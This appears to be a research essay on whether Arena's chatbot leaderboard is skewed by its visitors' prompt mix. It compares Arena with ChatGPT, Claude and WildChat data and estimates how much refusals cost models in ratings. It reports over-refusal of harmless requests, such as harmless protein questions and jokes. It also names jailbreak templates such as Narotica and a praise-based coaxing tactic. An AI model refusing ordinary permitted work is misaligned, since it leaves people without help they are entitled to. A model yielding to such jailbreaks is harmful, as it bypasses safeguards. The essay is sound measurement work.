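In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. She recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. She weighted their answers to match the age and education of American AI users, which she estimated from census data and published adoption rates. This weighting can't correct for other ways people who take paid online surveys differ from everyone else.

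ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of these users, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different ones for different tasks.

The survey divided tasks into six categories: coding, work or study, information, creative tasks, personal advice and companionship. The share of people who use AI for coding fell by 4.1 percentage points with each decade of age, while the share who use it for information rose by 1.5 points. A crowd of young programmers would therefore use AI for a different mix of tasks than the wider public. The survey had no separate category for sexual requests or attempts to get around a refusal, and some people might not admit to those in a survey.

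ChatGPT's users have also become a broader group. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, estimated from first names that about 80% of active users were men in the first months after its launch in 2022. By June 2025, the share with typically masculine names had fallen to 48%. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), typically feminine names account for more than half.

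### What people ask ChatGPT and Claude

The best data on everyday requests come from Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. An AI model assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, so that no researcher had to read it. In a test on 149 public messages, the model agreed only moderately with human readers about the broad topic, though more than the readers agreed with each other.

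By mid-2025, about 29% of messages asked for practical guidance, such as tutoring or how-to advice. Writing requests and searches for information each made up 24%, requests involving images and other media about 7%, and technical help about 5%. Nearly three-quarters of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to paid work.

LMArena labelled 25.8% of its battle prompts in mid-2025 as coding, about six times the share of programming in ChatGPT messages. It labelled 6.9% as mathematics, compared with 3% for mathematical calculation on ChatGPT. The two classifiers define their categories differently, and OpenAI's sample excludes programming done through its separate coding tools. But labelling differences alone probably don't explain the sixfold gap in coding.

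Arena looks less unusual when compared with Claude's users. Chatterji and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Handa and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude's developer, in which coding made up 33% of work-related conversations. This figure covers only work-related conversations, so it doesn't show that Claude users code more than Arena's visitors do, but it does show that how unusual Arena looks depends on which users critics compare it with.

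Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 that leaderboards like Arena often favour uses that aren't "what any normal person does in your product". The programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage on his blog on 1 May. Zuckerberg had a reason to play down the leaderboard, because three weeks earlier Arena had publicly criticised Meta for not making clear that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to voters. He gave no figures, although Meta can see what people ask its own assistant. The gap in coding requests supports his point about topics, but he wasn't talking about boundary tests, and a visitor who wants help with a spreadsheet formula gives a model little reason to refuse.

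Newer records show much the same everyday uses. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were the most common topics for a product with more than a billion users. Requests involving images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages.

Outside researchers have also obtained conversations directly from users. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Personal matters made up between 55% and 64% of conversations in each country. When a program grouped the conversations without fixed categories, health was the largest group in India and Brazil, and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan. The participants were mostly young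 people who do small paid jobs online, so they aren't typical of their countries, but unlike leaderboard voters, they didn't come to a website to compare models.

### Where disallowed requests disappear

None of OpenAI's 24 categories is for sexual content, disallowed requests or jailbreaks. Under its classification instructions, an erotic story would most naturally count as fiction. A prompt about a pirate who knows how to pick a lock might count as role play or how-to advice, and the question about a rude limerick might count as fiction or as a question about the model. Role play and games together made up only 0.4% of messages, but jailbreaks could be more common than that, since many would be counted under the task the user wanted done.

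The sample also leaves out accounts and conversations that probably contain more disallowed requests than average. Chatterji and colleagues excluded banned accounts, some of which OpenAI presumably banned for these requests. They also excluded deleted conversations, and someone who has tried to get erotica out of ChatGPT has a good reason to delete the conversation. They left out people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, people who gave their age as under 18, and anyone using ChatGPT without logging in. Most of these rules protect privacy, but a count of disallowed requests in the remaining conversations would probably be too low.

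OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) continues this work with messages up to September 2026. It tracks topics and whether people want information, a finished task or just to express themselves. An unofficial copy of OpenAI's methodology notes lists the same exclusions (banned accounts, deleted chats, opt-outs and minors). Neither gives the share of disallowed requests. OpenAI could calculate it fairly easily by running its own moderation service over a sample of ChatGPT messages before removing the banned accounts, and could publish only the total.

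Anthropic's figure on coding is limited in a different way, because Handa and colleagues kept only conversations that might involve a task from someone's job. That filter would have removed most requests for erotica before the count. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that Anthropic's later reports separate personal use from work and coursework, but that the company, like OpenAI, releases only summary statistics that outsiders can't reanalyse.

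Donated histories avoid the company's filters, but their owners can delete conversations first or decline to take part. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted the conversations by topic, purpose and manner of use, and didn't look for disallowed requests. Running OpenAI's moderation service over the messages would give a rate of flagged messages to compare with Arena's, at least for these four countries.

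### A free chatbot without votes

WildChat comes closest to a fair comparison, except in who its users were. Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots on Hugging Face, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Anyone who agreed to let the researchers publish their conversations could use the chatbots for free without an account. The service had no leaderboard or voting. Between April 2023 and the end of April 2024, it collected 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

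Zhao and colleagues compared several collections by running OpenAI's moderation service over them. It flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat but only 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the million conversations from Arena's site. The second figure comes from a random sample of 1,000 examples, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 4%, still well below WildChat's rate. Zeng and colleagues' figure for all the English messages, 3.65%, falls in that range.

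The periods only partly overlap, and 53% of WildChat's messages were in English, compared with 78% on Arena's site. The classifier may work better in some languages than in others. But neither difference seems likely to produce a rate almost twice as high.

WildChat users weren't comparing answers for a leaderboard, so voting can't have brought these requests there. Free access without an account could have, since it suits people who don't want their name attached to a request and people who have lost their ChatGPT accounts. Arena's site offered the same anonymity in 2023, and the flagged share was no higher in its battles than in its traffic as a whole. Voting itself is therefore less likely to have attracted sexual requests, although a leaderboard could still attract other kinds of boundary testing.

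WildChat's requests were also unusual in their subjects. In a sample of 1,000 English conversations, 62% began with a request for creative writing or similar assistance, and only 7% with one about coding. *WildVis* (2024), which maps both collections, likewise finds more creative writing in WildChat than in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Much of the flagged content probably comes from stories, since sexual content accounts for 88.5% of WildChat's flagged user messages. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) repeatedly found explicit material in the story prompts, along with many prompts on the border between crude humour and erotica that even a human reader struggles to classify.

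Some of these people used the same jailbreak many times. Zhao and colleagues searched for seven well-known jailbreak templates and found 9,845 uses. One template, called Narotica, appeared 3,903 times from 211 addresses, an average of about 18 uses each. At most 0.6% of addresses used any of the seven templates, assuming no address used more than one. If each use was one message, these templates alone made up 0.37% of user messages, about the same as Zeng and colleagues' corrected estimate for every kind of jailbreak wording on Arena's site.

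More flagged requests don't necessarily mean more refusals. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M were refusals, compared with less than 1% in WildChat. The choice of models explains at least part of this difference, since Arena's site offered 25 models and WildChat offered only versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The paper also describes people on Arena's site praising a model's answer to coax it further into a jailbreak. Praise such as "Great, keep going" contains no words that a word-based classifier would flag.

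Other collections give very different rates. ShareGPT consists of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to publish, and in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues only 0.16% of its user messages were flagged, presumably because people are more willing to publish code than erotica. The rate on Arena's site was 19 times ShareGPT's and half WildChat's. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, between 6.8% and 9.7% of conversations contained toxic user messages, depending on the classifier. Those figures are higher than Arena's, but they count conversations rather than messages, so the two aren't directly comparable. Only the companies themselves could draw a random sample of their traffic.

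### Whether Arena gets more of these requests

| Record | Whose requests | Unit | Flagged as toxic or unsafe | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, WildChat | Users of a free service without accounts, April 2023 to April 2024 | User message | 6.05% | Same classifier and unit as Arena's 3%, but not ordinary users |
| Zhao and colleagues, ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who published conversations | User message | 0.16% | Same classifier and unit, but users chose what to show |
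| *ShareChat* | Users of five commercial chatbots | Conversation | 6.8% to 9.7% | No direct comparison with a share of requests |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Logged-in ChatGPT users, May 2024 to June 2025 | Message | No figure | Comparison of topics only |
| Handa and colleagues, as cited by Chatterji and colleagues | Claude users with a possible work task | Conversation | Filter removes most private requests | Comparison of work topics only |
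| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Paid donors in four countries, December 2022 to February 2026 | Conversation | No figure | Comparison of topics, and of flags if someone runs the classifier |
| Zou | American adult AI users, June 2026 | Person | No figure | Comparison of users and broad tasks |

No record meets all four conditions, so nobody has shown directly that Arena's visitors send more of any of these requests than ordinary users do.

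Sexual requests probably made up a larger share on Arena than on ChatGPT. In 2023, 62% of flagged conversations on Arena had a sexual flag, which suggests that about 2% of requests were sexual. On ChatGPT, new stories, poems, letters and posts made up about a tenth of messages in 2024 and 2025. Erotica would have to account for around a fifth of these to reach 2% of all messages, unless much of it fell under editing, role play or images. That seems high for a tool that people mostly use for advice, information and everyday writing, but OpenAI's exclusions and the different years make the comparison uncertain. Sexual content was clearly not overrepresented on Arena compared with WildChat. Violent content is harder to judge because it makes up a small part of the flagged messages and there is no figure for everyday use to compare it with.

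Arena's site probably also gets a higher share of jailbreak attempts than ChatGPT, though this is an inference from ChatGPT's scale. In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users were sending about 18 billion messages a week. If 0.35% of those had been jailbreak attempts, the lowest estimate for Arena's site in 2023, that would be 63 million a week, or one for every 11 users. A lower rate seems more plausible because most people bring tasks that would never need a jailbreak, although a small group of persistent users could in principle send that many, as the Narotica users did on a smaller scale.

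Nobody has counted harmless boundary tests on Arena or among ordinary users' requests, so it is unknown whether they are more common on Arena. Some Arena visitors come to try out new models, but ordinary users are curious too, especially when they first get an assistant. Human readers could label random samples of Arena's 2025 battle prompts and of donated ChatGPT messages from the same months, using one written definition of a boundary test. They would need to see the surrounding conversation, because "Would you write that?" could be a test or an ordinary request.

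## How voters treat refusals: studies of recorded votes

Arena's released battles include both answers and the vote, so researchers can check how often a refusal wins, though not why the visitor wrote the prompt. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) did this for an early release, with models from 2023 and early 2024. It found that voters rarely prefer a refusal, and that an automatic classifier rated as harmless most of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds.

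### Finding the refusals

The release contained 57,477 battles. Pasch kept the 49,938 in which the visitor sent a single prompt, so that each vote was about the first pair of answers. He then sorted all 99,876 answers into ethical refusals, technical refusals, two kinds of disclaimer and normal answers. In a disclaimer, the model raises an ethical concern or states a limitation but still attempts the task. One model, for example, said it didn't encourage gambling and then gave the betting formula.

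To sort so many answers, Pasch trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled ones. Refusals are rare, so he searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", which turned up about 6,700 battles. He took both answers from 1,750 of them. An answer that gave both ethical and technical reasons counted as ethical. A bare "I cannot help with that request" in reply to a question about hacking also counted as ethical, so some of the study's ethical refusals give no reason.

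The classifier correctly classified 88% of the labelled answers that Pasch had held back for testing. Those answers came from the same phrase search, so its accuracy may differ on the whole release, where refusals are much rarer. Its mistakes probably make refusals look less unpopular than they are, because normal answers mislabelled as refusals will win more often than true refusals do.

### What a refusal costs

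| Type of answer | Number | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 87.16% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 1.24% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 5.74% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 2.66% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 3.21% | 16% | 46% | 39% |

Ethical refusals won 8% of their votes, half the rate of technical refusals and less than a quarter of the rate of normal answers. Ethical refusals also had many ties, probably including battles in which both models refused and the voter had little to choose between. Against normal answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of votes and technical refusals won 13%. Pasch calls this lower chance of winning the *refusal penalty*.

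Answers with an ethical disclaimer, which voice a concern and then do the task, did much better than outright refusals. They won slightly more often overall than normal answers did, partly because some of them were matched against refusals. Against normal answers, they won 27% of the time.

These percentages reflect other differences between answers as well as the effect of refusing. Refusals are usually short, for instance, and Arena's voters tend to prefer longer answers. Pasch therefore used a linear regression to estimate the effect of refusing, controlling for which model wrote the answer, the type of answer it was compared with, the length of both answers and how closely they matched the prompt. With these controls, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 32. For a technical refusal, the figures were 21 and 16.

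The 37-point penalty is larger than the simple 28-point gap between normal answers and ethical refusals. Part of the reason seems to be that the models that refused more were otherwise better than average. A regression in Pasch's companion paper that uses the same votes, but doesn't adjust for which model wrote the answer, gives a smaller penalty of 32 points.

However, the 37 points can't apply to every model, because normal answers won only 36% of votes on average and no answer can win less than 0%. A linear regression doesn't enforce this limit. Comparing the win rates directly is safer. Normal answers won 36% of votes overall, while ethical refusals won 4% when they faced a normal answer. The number of rating points a model loses also depends on how often it refuses.

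An ethical refusal that was one standard deviation longer was 9 points more likely to win, and one that matched the prompt's wording and subject one standard deviation more closely was 1.6 points more likely to win. Pasch takes these results as a reason to explain refusals and suggest alternatives. But one standard deviation is probably a large increase in length for a refusal, since most refusals are short and the standard deviation seems to be calculated across all answers. Length made no clear difference to technical refusals.

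### Most refused prompts were not flagged

Pasch also ran OpenAI's moderation service on the prompts that had drawn an ethical refusal, and it flagged 30% of them. The rest were often minor requests, such as for a lighthearted joke or a way to cheat in a video game.

| Prompt that drew an ethical refusal | Refusals | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% |
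| Flagged | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Flagged as illicit | 443 | 15% | 34% | 51% |
| Flagged as illicit and violent | 199 | 15% | 34% | 51% |
| Flagged as hate | 41 | 17% | 44% | 39% |
| Flagged as harassment | 98 | 11% | 45% | 44% |
| Flagged as violence | 234 | 5% | 57% | 38% |
| Flagged as sexual | 42 | 5% | 57% | 38% |

About three-quarters of the votes that ethical refusals lost were on unflagged prompts, and refusals won slightly more often on flagged prompts than on unflagged ones. Malicious visitors who ask for harmful content and vote against a model that refuses therefore don't explain most of the refusal penalty.

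The votes on illicit requests fit the simple explanation even less well. Excluding ties, refusals won about three in ten of these votes, even though the voters had written the requests themselves. Some voters may have been testing whether a model would refuse, and rewarded it when it did. On prompts flagged as hate, refusals won 17% of all votes, including ties, but that is only seven wins out of 41, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%.

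Voters may still be less forgiving of refusals than these figures suggest, because Pasch did not adjust for how the other model responded. On a flagged prompt, the other model is more likely to refuse too, so voters less often compare a refusal with a full answer. The higher share of ties on flagged prompts is consistent with this. Even on illicit requests, refusals lost more than twice as often as they won.

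Users can test a model's boundaries in harmless words that the classifier doesn't flag, for example by asking for a joke about men and then one about women to see whether the model treats them differently. The classifier also misses some hostile prompts, as Zeng and colleagues found in the 2023 conversations.

The 1,859 unflagged cases are therefore probably a mixture of ordinary requests that a model wrongly refused, playful tests, and harmful requests that the classifier missed. It matters which of these is most common, because a refusal to help with an ordinary video game question would presumably annoy ordinary users too, which makes the lost vote useful information for them. If most of the prompts are tests, however, models are ranked lower for refusals that ordinary users would seldom see.

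Pasch gives examples but no count, though human readers could label all 1,859 prompts in a few days.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The table of flagged prompts probably contains errors. The rates for "illicit" and "illicit and violent" are identical, as are those for "violence" and "sexual", even though the categories differ greatly in size. If the illicit row is correct, the total for all flagged prompts implies that refusals on the other 353 won about 6% of votes and lost about 54%, which is close to the violence row. The two larger categories may therefore be correct and the two smaller ones copies, but only Pasch can confirm this. Until then, the 5% figure for sexual requests is unreliable.

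There is also a smaller error in the regression results. The main table gives the effect of an ethical refusal on ties as 0.5 points, while the appendix gives it as 5.5. The changes in wins, losses and ties have to add up to zero, so the appendix figure must be right. Neither error affects the main finding.

Only one person labelled the training examples. Pasch had GPT-4 Turbo label the same answers, and its agreement with the human labels was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Pasch then reviewed 50 of the disagreements and found the human label right in 49, but a second person would have been a more independent check. The gap between refusals and normal answers is so large that mislabelling is unlikely to account for it. Mislabelling could more easily affect the comparison between ethical and technical refusals, since some answers give both reasons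 or neither.

Pasch excluded longer conversations from the study, partly because they might involve jailbreaking. These made up 13% of the battles and included those in which visitors kept pushing after a refusal. Someone who argues with two models until one complies might penalize the other more heavily than a visitor who sends one prompt, but the study can't show how large that penalty is.

The models are also old. Current models may refuse less often or more tactfully, which would change how voters react. But in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), an analysis of 3,200 pairs of queries and responses, most models still justified refusals on ethical grounds in a way that blamed the user.

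Recorded votes don't include voters' reasons. Someone who voted against a refusal may have found it preachy, needed the information or thought the other answer was good. Experiments that assign refusals to participants, such as those in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), are better suited to separating these reasons. Pasch also warns that Arena's participants select themselves and may not represent other users.

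### AI judges and the same refusals

Developers increasingly use AI models in place of human voters to compare answers. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge pairs of answers that Arena's visitors had already voted on. Each AI judge saw the prompt and both answers, but not the names of the models that wrote them, and picked a winner or declared a tie. Because the visitors and the AI judges compared the same answers to the same prompts, any difference in the results comes from who was judging.

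| Judge | Ethical refusals won | Lost | Tied | Ethical refusals, ties as half a win | Technical refusals, ties as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's voters | 8% | 51% | 41% | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 40.5% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

Pasch emphasises that ethical refusals won nearly four times as often with GPT-4o as with human voters. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the AI judges rarely declared ties on any kind of answer. Ethical refusals lost almost exactly as often with GPT-4o as with the voters. If a tie counts as half a win, as it does in Arena's scores, ethical refusals score 40.5% with GPT-4o and 28.5% with the voters. This difference is still large, but for technical refusals there is almost none.

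The regressions show the same pattern. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 points when humans voted, 23 when Llama judged and 12 when GPT-4o judged. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with human voters and with GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama. Human voters penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both AI judges did the opposite.

Pasch calls this a "moderation bias" in AI judges and suspects that it arises because developers reward caution in training. He didn't test that explanation, and he doesn't claim that the human voters are right. A refusal may protect someone other than the voter, such as a child or the target of a threat, and a vote for the more helpful answer doesn't reflect that person's interests.

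The comparison shows that the size of the refusal penalty on Arena depends on who is judging as well as on the prompts. The gap doesn't show that Arena's voters are unusually harsh, because AI judges are not a substitute for ordinary users, who might agree with the voters, with GPT-4o or with neither.

### What people do after a refusal

A vote shows which of two answers somebody preferred, but most people use one chatbot at a time and never see the alternative. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what these users do when a model refuses. Because chatbots' answers vary randomly, a model will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. The data came from direct chats on Arena's site and conversations on WildChat, the free chatbot service without voting.

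The study covers 15 models, some in more than one set of conversations, and has precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and conversation set. In seven of these, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. In the other six, there was no clear effect. Llama-2-13B-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, so consistently that there were too few comparable answers to measure the effect.

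Users of Koala-13B were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for the content and riskiness of the prompts. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model replies, so simple comparisons can greatly overstate how much refusals cause users to leave.

Kireyev criticises Pasch's vote study for making no causal adjustment of this kind. The criticism applies less to votes than to continued chats, because both models in a battle answer the same prompt from the same person, so a visitor's impatience affects both. Pasch also adjusts for which model wrote the answer. A different bias remains, because most battles end without a vote. If a refusal makes visitors more likely to vote, or more likely to leave, the recorded votes won't represent everyone who saw a refusal.

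People who send riskier requests may mind refusals less. With GPT-4o, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points in a general sample of WildChat traffic, but by only 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky prompts. Kireyev concludes that the size of this drop depends partly on the users. In one group of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Some of these users may have been deliberately probing the model.

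A crowd with many boundary testers would therefore cause more refusals, but each one might hurt a model's ranking less, because testers expect refusals and sometimes approve of them. Pasch's higher win rates on flagged prompts are consistent with this, although continuing a conversation and choosing between two answers are different behaviours. Kireyev warns against applying the estimates to consumer products, since the users of both sites are disproportionately enthusiasts and testers.

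### Competition for risky prompts

Pasch took the prompts as given, but people also decide whether to send a risky prompt. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) analyses this decision together with people's choice between chatbots, using Arena's data. It applies a discrete choice model, a standard tool in economics that infers how much people value each option from their choices, assuming they pick the one they value most. The model estimates how much people want to make risky requests and which chatbot they think answers best, given that it may refuse.

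Studies of recorded votes find that proprietary models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, give better answers overall but refuse more often than open-source models. This lets weaker open-source models compete on risky prompts. For example, a novelist might ask for a scene in which a duke poisons his brother. If the best model refuses and a mediocre one writes a passable scene, the mediocre model wins, even though it would lose on almost all other prompts.

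Kireyev and Vitorino then consider what would happen if every model had to follow the same moderation policy. Weaker models would lose this advantage, and the market could become more concentrated in favour of proprietary models. Both researchers present this as a possible drawback to weigh against the gain in safety.

This supports the mechanism behind the complaint about Arena, in which a strong but cautious model loses votes to a weaker one because it refuses. How much refusals matter is unclear, because the London School of Economics' repository has only the abstract, which gives no estimates and doesn't define a risky prompt.

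Inferring market shares from votes also requires assumptions about how people behave outside battles. ChatGPT's users can learn what it refuses, then stop asking or take those requests to another chatbot, much as some people in Arena's direct chats seem to have taken theirs to Vicuna-33B.

### How tastes vary with the prompt

Voters' tastes in other aspects of an answer also depend on what they asked. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, preliminary draft, December 2025) examines this in Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. Caoui represents each prompt as numbers that capture its content and lets voters' tastes vary with those numbers. The estimated preference for a style can therefore differ between, for example, travel plans and code.

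Voters' preferences differed considerably between types of prompt. Voters liked complex language in answers about mathematics and coding but disliked it in most answers that gave practical guidance. Bold text, tables and lists helped most when people wanted information or guidance. Models with high scores on coding tests did better on technical prompts and worse on writing, casual conversation and requests for information. Models with high scores on knowledge tests had an advantage on every kind of prompt.

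On average, voters also strongly disliked answers that were tentative or negative in tone. Refusals are often one or both, so some of the refusal penalty may reflect a broader dislike of discouraging answers. Pasch's results suggest this isn't the whole explanation, since answers with ethical disclaimers include similar concerns but lose far fewer votes.

Caoui uses these estimates to calculate how much ordinary users gained from better chatbots between July 2024 and July 2025. He reweights the results to match the mix of requests that Chatterji and colleagues found on ChatGPT. The value to the average user rose by 38% if people pick the best model for each request, and by 54% if they stay with one company. For coding, 71% of the gain came from more capable models. For practical guidance, nearly half came from tone, readability and formatting.

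The same reweighting could make a leaderboard more representative of everyday topics, but it assumes that Arena voters judge answers to a recipe question, for example, as ChatGPT users with the same question would. It also can't correct for an excess of boundary tests, because the ChatGPT study doesn't report how common they are in everyday use.

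## How far the mix of requests can move a ranking: calculation and reanalysis

Models lose votes when they refuse, but losing votes on a rare kind of prompt may hardly affect a model's rank. The win rates Pasch found let us estimate how many rating points a model loses by refusing.

### From refusals to rating points

Suppose that a model refuses while its rival answers in a share r of their battles. In those battles it scores q on average, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. In all the others it scores p0. Its overall win rate is then

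W = (1 − r) × p0 + r × q

For two models that are equally good when both answer, p0 is 0.5. If one of them refuses in 5% of battles and scores 0.04 in those battles, its overall win rate is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.04, or 47.7%. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that into a 16-point deficit.

A plausible range for q is 0.04 to 0.285. Ethical refusals won 4% of votes against normal answers, but using that figure treats every tie as a loss. Counting ties as half a win, they scored 28.5% overall, which is probably too high because it includes battles in which both models refused.

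| Share of battles in which only this model refuses | Points lost if q = 0.04 | Points lost if q = 0.285 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2.5% | 8 | 4 |
| 5% | 16 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 32 | 15 |

Doubling the share from 2.5% to 5% therefore lowers a model's score by another 4 to 8 points. In Pasch's data, 2.66% of all answers were ethical refusals, so an average model of 2023 or early 2024 belonged near the second row or a little above it. A model in the third row refused about twice as often.

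Part of this range comes from how ties are treated, which is open to dispute. Tang (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, recommends that rating systems reconsider what a draw means and account for the query's properties. This seems especially relevant to refusals, because a visitor who votes for a tie between two refusals may be annoyed with both models or satisfied with both, and neither reaction is evidence that the models are equally capable.

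Refusals lower a model's rating more against weaker rivals, because the model loses votes it would probably have won. A model that beats a weaker rival 75% of the time leads it by 191 points. If it refuses in 5% of their battles and scores 0.04 in those, its lead drops to 159. This loss of about 31 points is twice the loss from the same refusals against an equally strong rival. The calculation assumes that voters dislike a refusal just as much when the other answer is mediocre, which may overstate the loss. But the result fits Kireyev and Vitorino's account, in which weaker models compete by answering requests that stronger ones refuse.

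### What 4 to 8 points are worth

The gaps between today's top models are about this size. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models in its text ranking, which it presents as showing which model is best at "everyday chat". Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of the next model, and the top ten were within 26 points of each other.

Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth with 1,507, and the next five models were within 6 points of it. Losing 8 points would have dropped it to tenth or lower, and gaining 8 would have lifted it to third. A change of 4 points would have moved it by at most two places.

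Arena describes models within 5 points of each other as statistically indistinguishable, so an effect of this size is about as large as the noise in the votes. Unlike the noise, the effect doesn't shrink as votes accumulate.

### Three conditions for a bias

Ordinary users presumably dislike many refusals, as Arena's visitors do, so cautious models would lose points in a ranking based on either group's votes. The bias is only the extra loss from Arena's visitors sending more of the prompts that cautious models refuse.

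Between two otherwise equal models, that extra loss is approximately

695 × (share of such prompts on Arena − share in ordinary use) × (difference in refusal rates) × (0.5 − q)

The 695 converts a win rate near 50% into rating points, at about 7 points per percentage point. The third factor is the difference between the two models' refusal rates on those prompts. Only the difference matters, because the battle is roughly a tie when both models refuse, and a model regains votes when only its rival refuses.

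The factors multiply, so the bias disappears if any one of them is zero. If Arena's visitors send no more of these prompts than other people do, the ranking penalizes cautious models only as much as ordinary users would. If all models refuse equally often, refusals don't put any model at a disadvantage. And if voters didn't mind refusals, q would be 0.5 and extra prompts wouldn't bias the ranking.

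In an invented example, such prompts make up 5% of Arena's battles and 1% of ordinary use, and the cautious model's refusal rate on them is 50 percentage points higher than its rival's. The cautious model then loses between 3 and 6 points because of the mix. This assumes that q is the same for Arena's voters and ordinary users. If ordinary users are more forgiving of refusals, the ranking is off by more than that.

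The difference in shares is the least certain of these factors, because nobody has measured both shares in the same way.

### How much today's models differ

Refusal rates vary widely, at least in biology. In May 2026, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues sent 19 models 141 requests for help with protein research (*RefusalBench*, 2026). The requests came in sets of three that shared a task but differed in target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms. They sent each request to each model five times, and a panel of AI judges classified the answers.

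| Model | Human protein | Dangerous pathogen | Toxin or most regulated | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
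| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Kimi K2.6 and Llama 3.3 70B are the two extremes of the panel. Even on the harmless human proteins, six models refused about a third of requests or more, while the other thirteen refused 6% or less.

These requests are not a sample of Arena's traffic, and few visitors are likely to ask for help designing a protein. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 73 percentage points more of the harmless requests than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. If requests like these made up 1% of Arena's battles and never came up in ordinary use, that mix would lower Opus 4.7's Arena score by only 1 or 2 points relative to Gemini's. Claude Opus 4.6 refused three-quarters of all the biology requests and still ranked seventh in Arena's text ranking in November, so a high refusal rate on a narrow subject evidently doesn't keep a model out of the top ten.

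A model's refusal rate in one test may also differ from its rate on Arena, depending on how the site connects to the model and what instructions it adds. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason label, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a filter working alongside the model. They attribute the result to Anthropic's service as a whole, not to the model alone. When they varied the opening instructions on a smaller set of prompts, the refusal rates of three models from other companies shifted by 27 to 87 percentage points.

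### Why Llama 3 did so well

Researchers have also reanalysed actual votes to explain surprising ranks. In April 2024, Meta's Llama 3 70B reached the top of Arena's English list, level with larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. In *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024), LMSYS, the site's organiser, examined Llama 3 70B's battles against five top models.

Llama 3's results varied widely with the type of prompt. It did best on brainstorming and writing and worst on technical tasks such as mathematics and translation. The organisers also had GPT-4 Turbo check prompts against seven criteria for difficulty, such as whether a prompt asked for a specific output or needed specialist knowledge. In 1,000 battles against the three highest-ranked models, Llama 3's win rate fell from the high 50s to the low 40s, in per cent, as prompts met more of these criteria.

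If those ends were 57% and 42%, swapping easy prompts for hard ones in a tenth of all battles would lower the model's overall win rate by 1.5 percentage points. That is about 10 rating points, more than the estimated drop from doubling the share of refused prompts, and it doesn't depend on any model refusing a prompt. Critics who worry about jailbreaks may therefore be overlooking a larger effect of the prompt mix. The direction of this effect depends on the model. A crowd that sends more code and harder questions than ordinary users do would have lowered Llama 3's rating.

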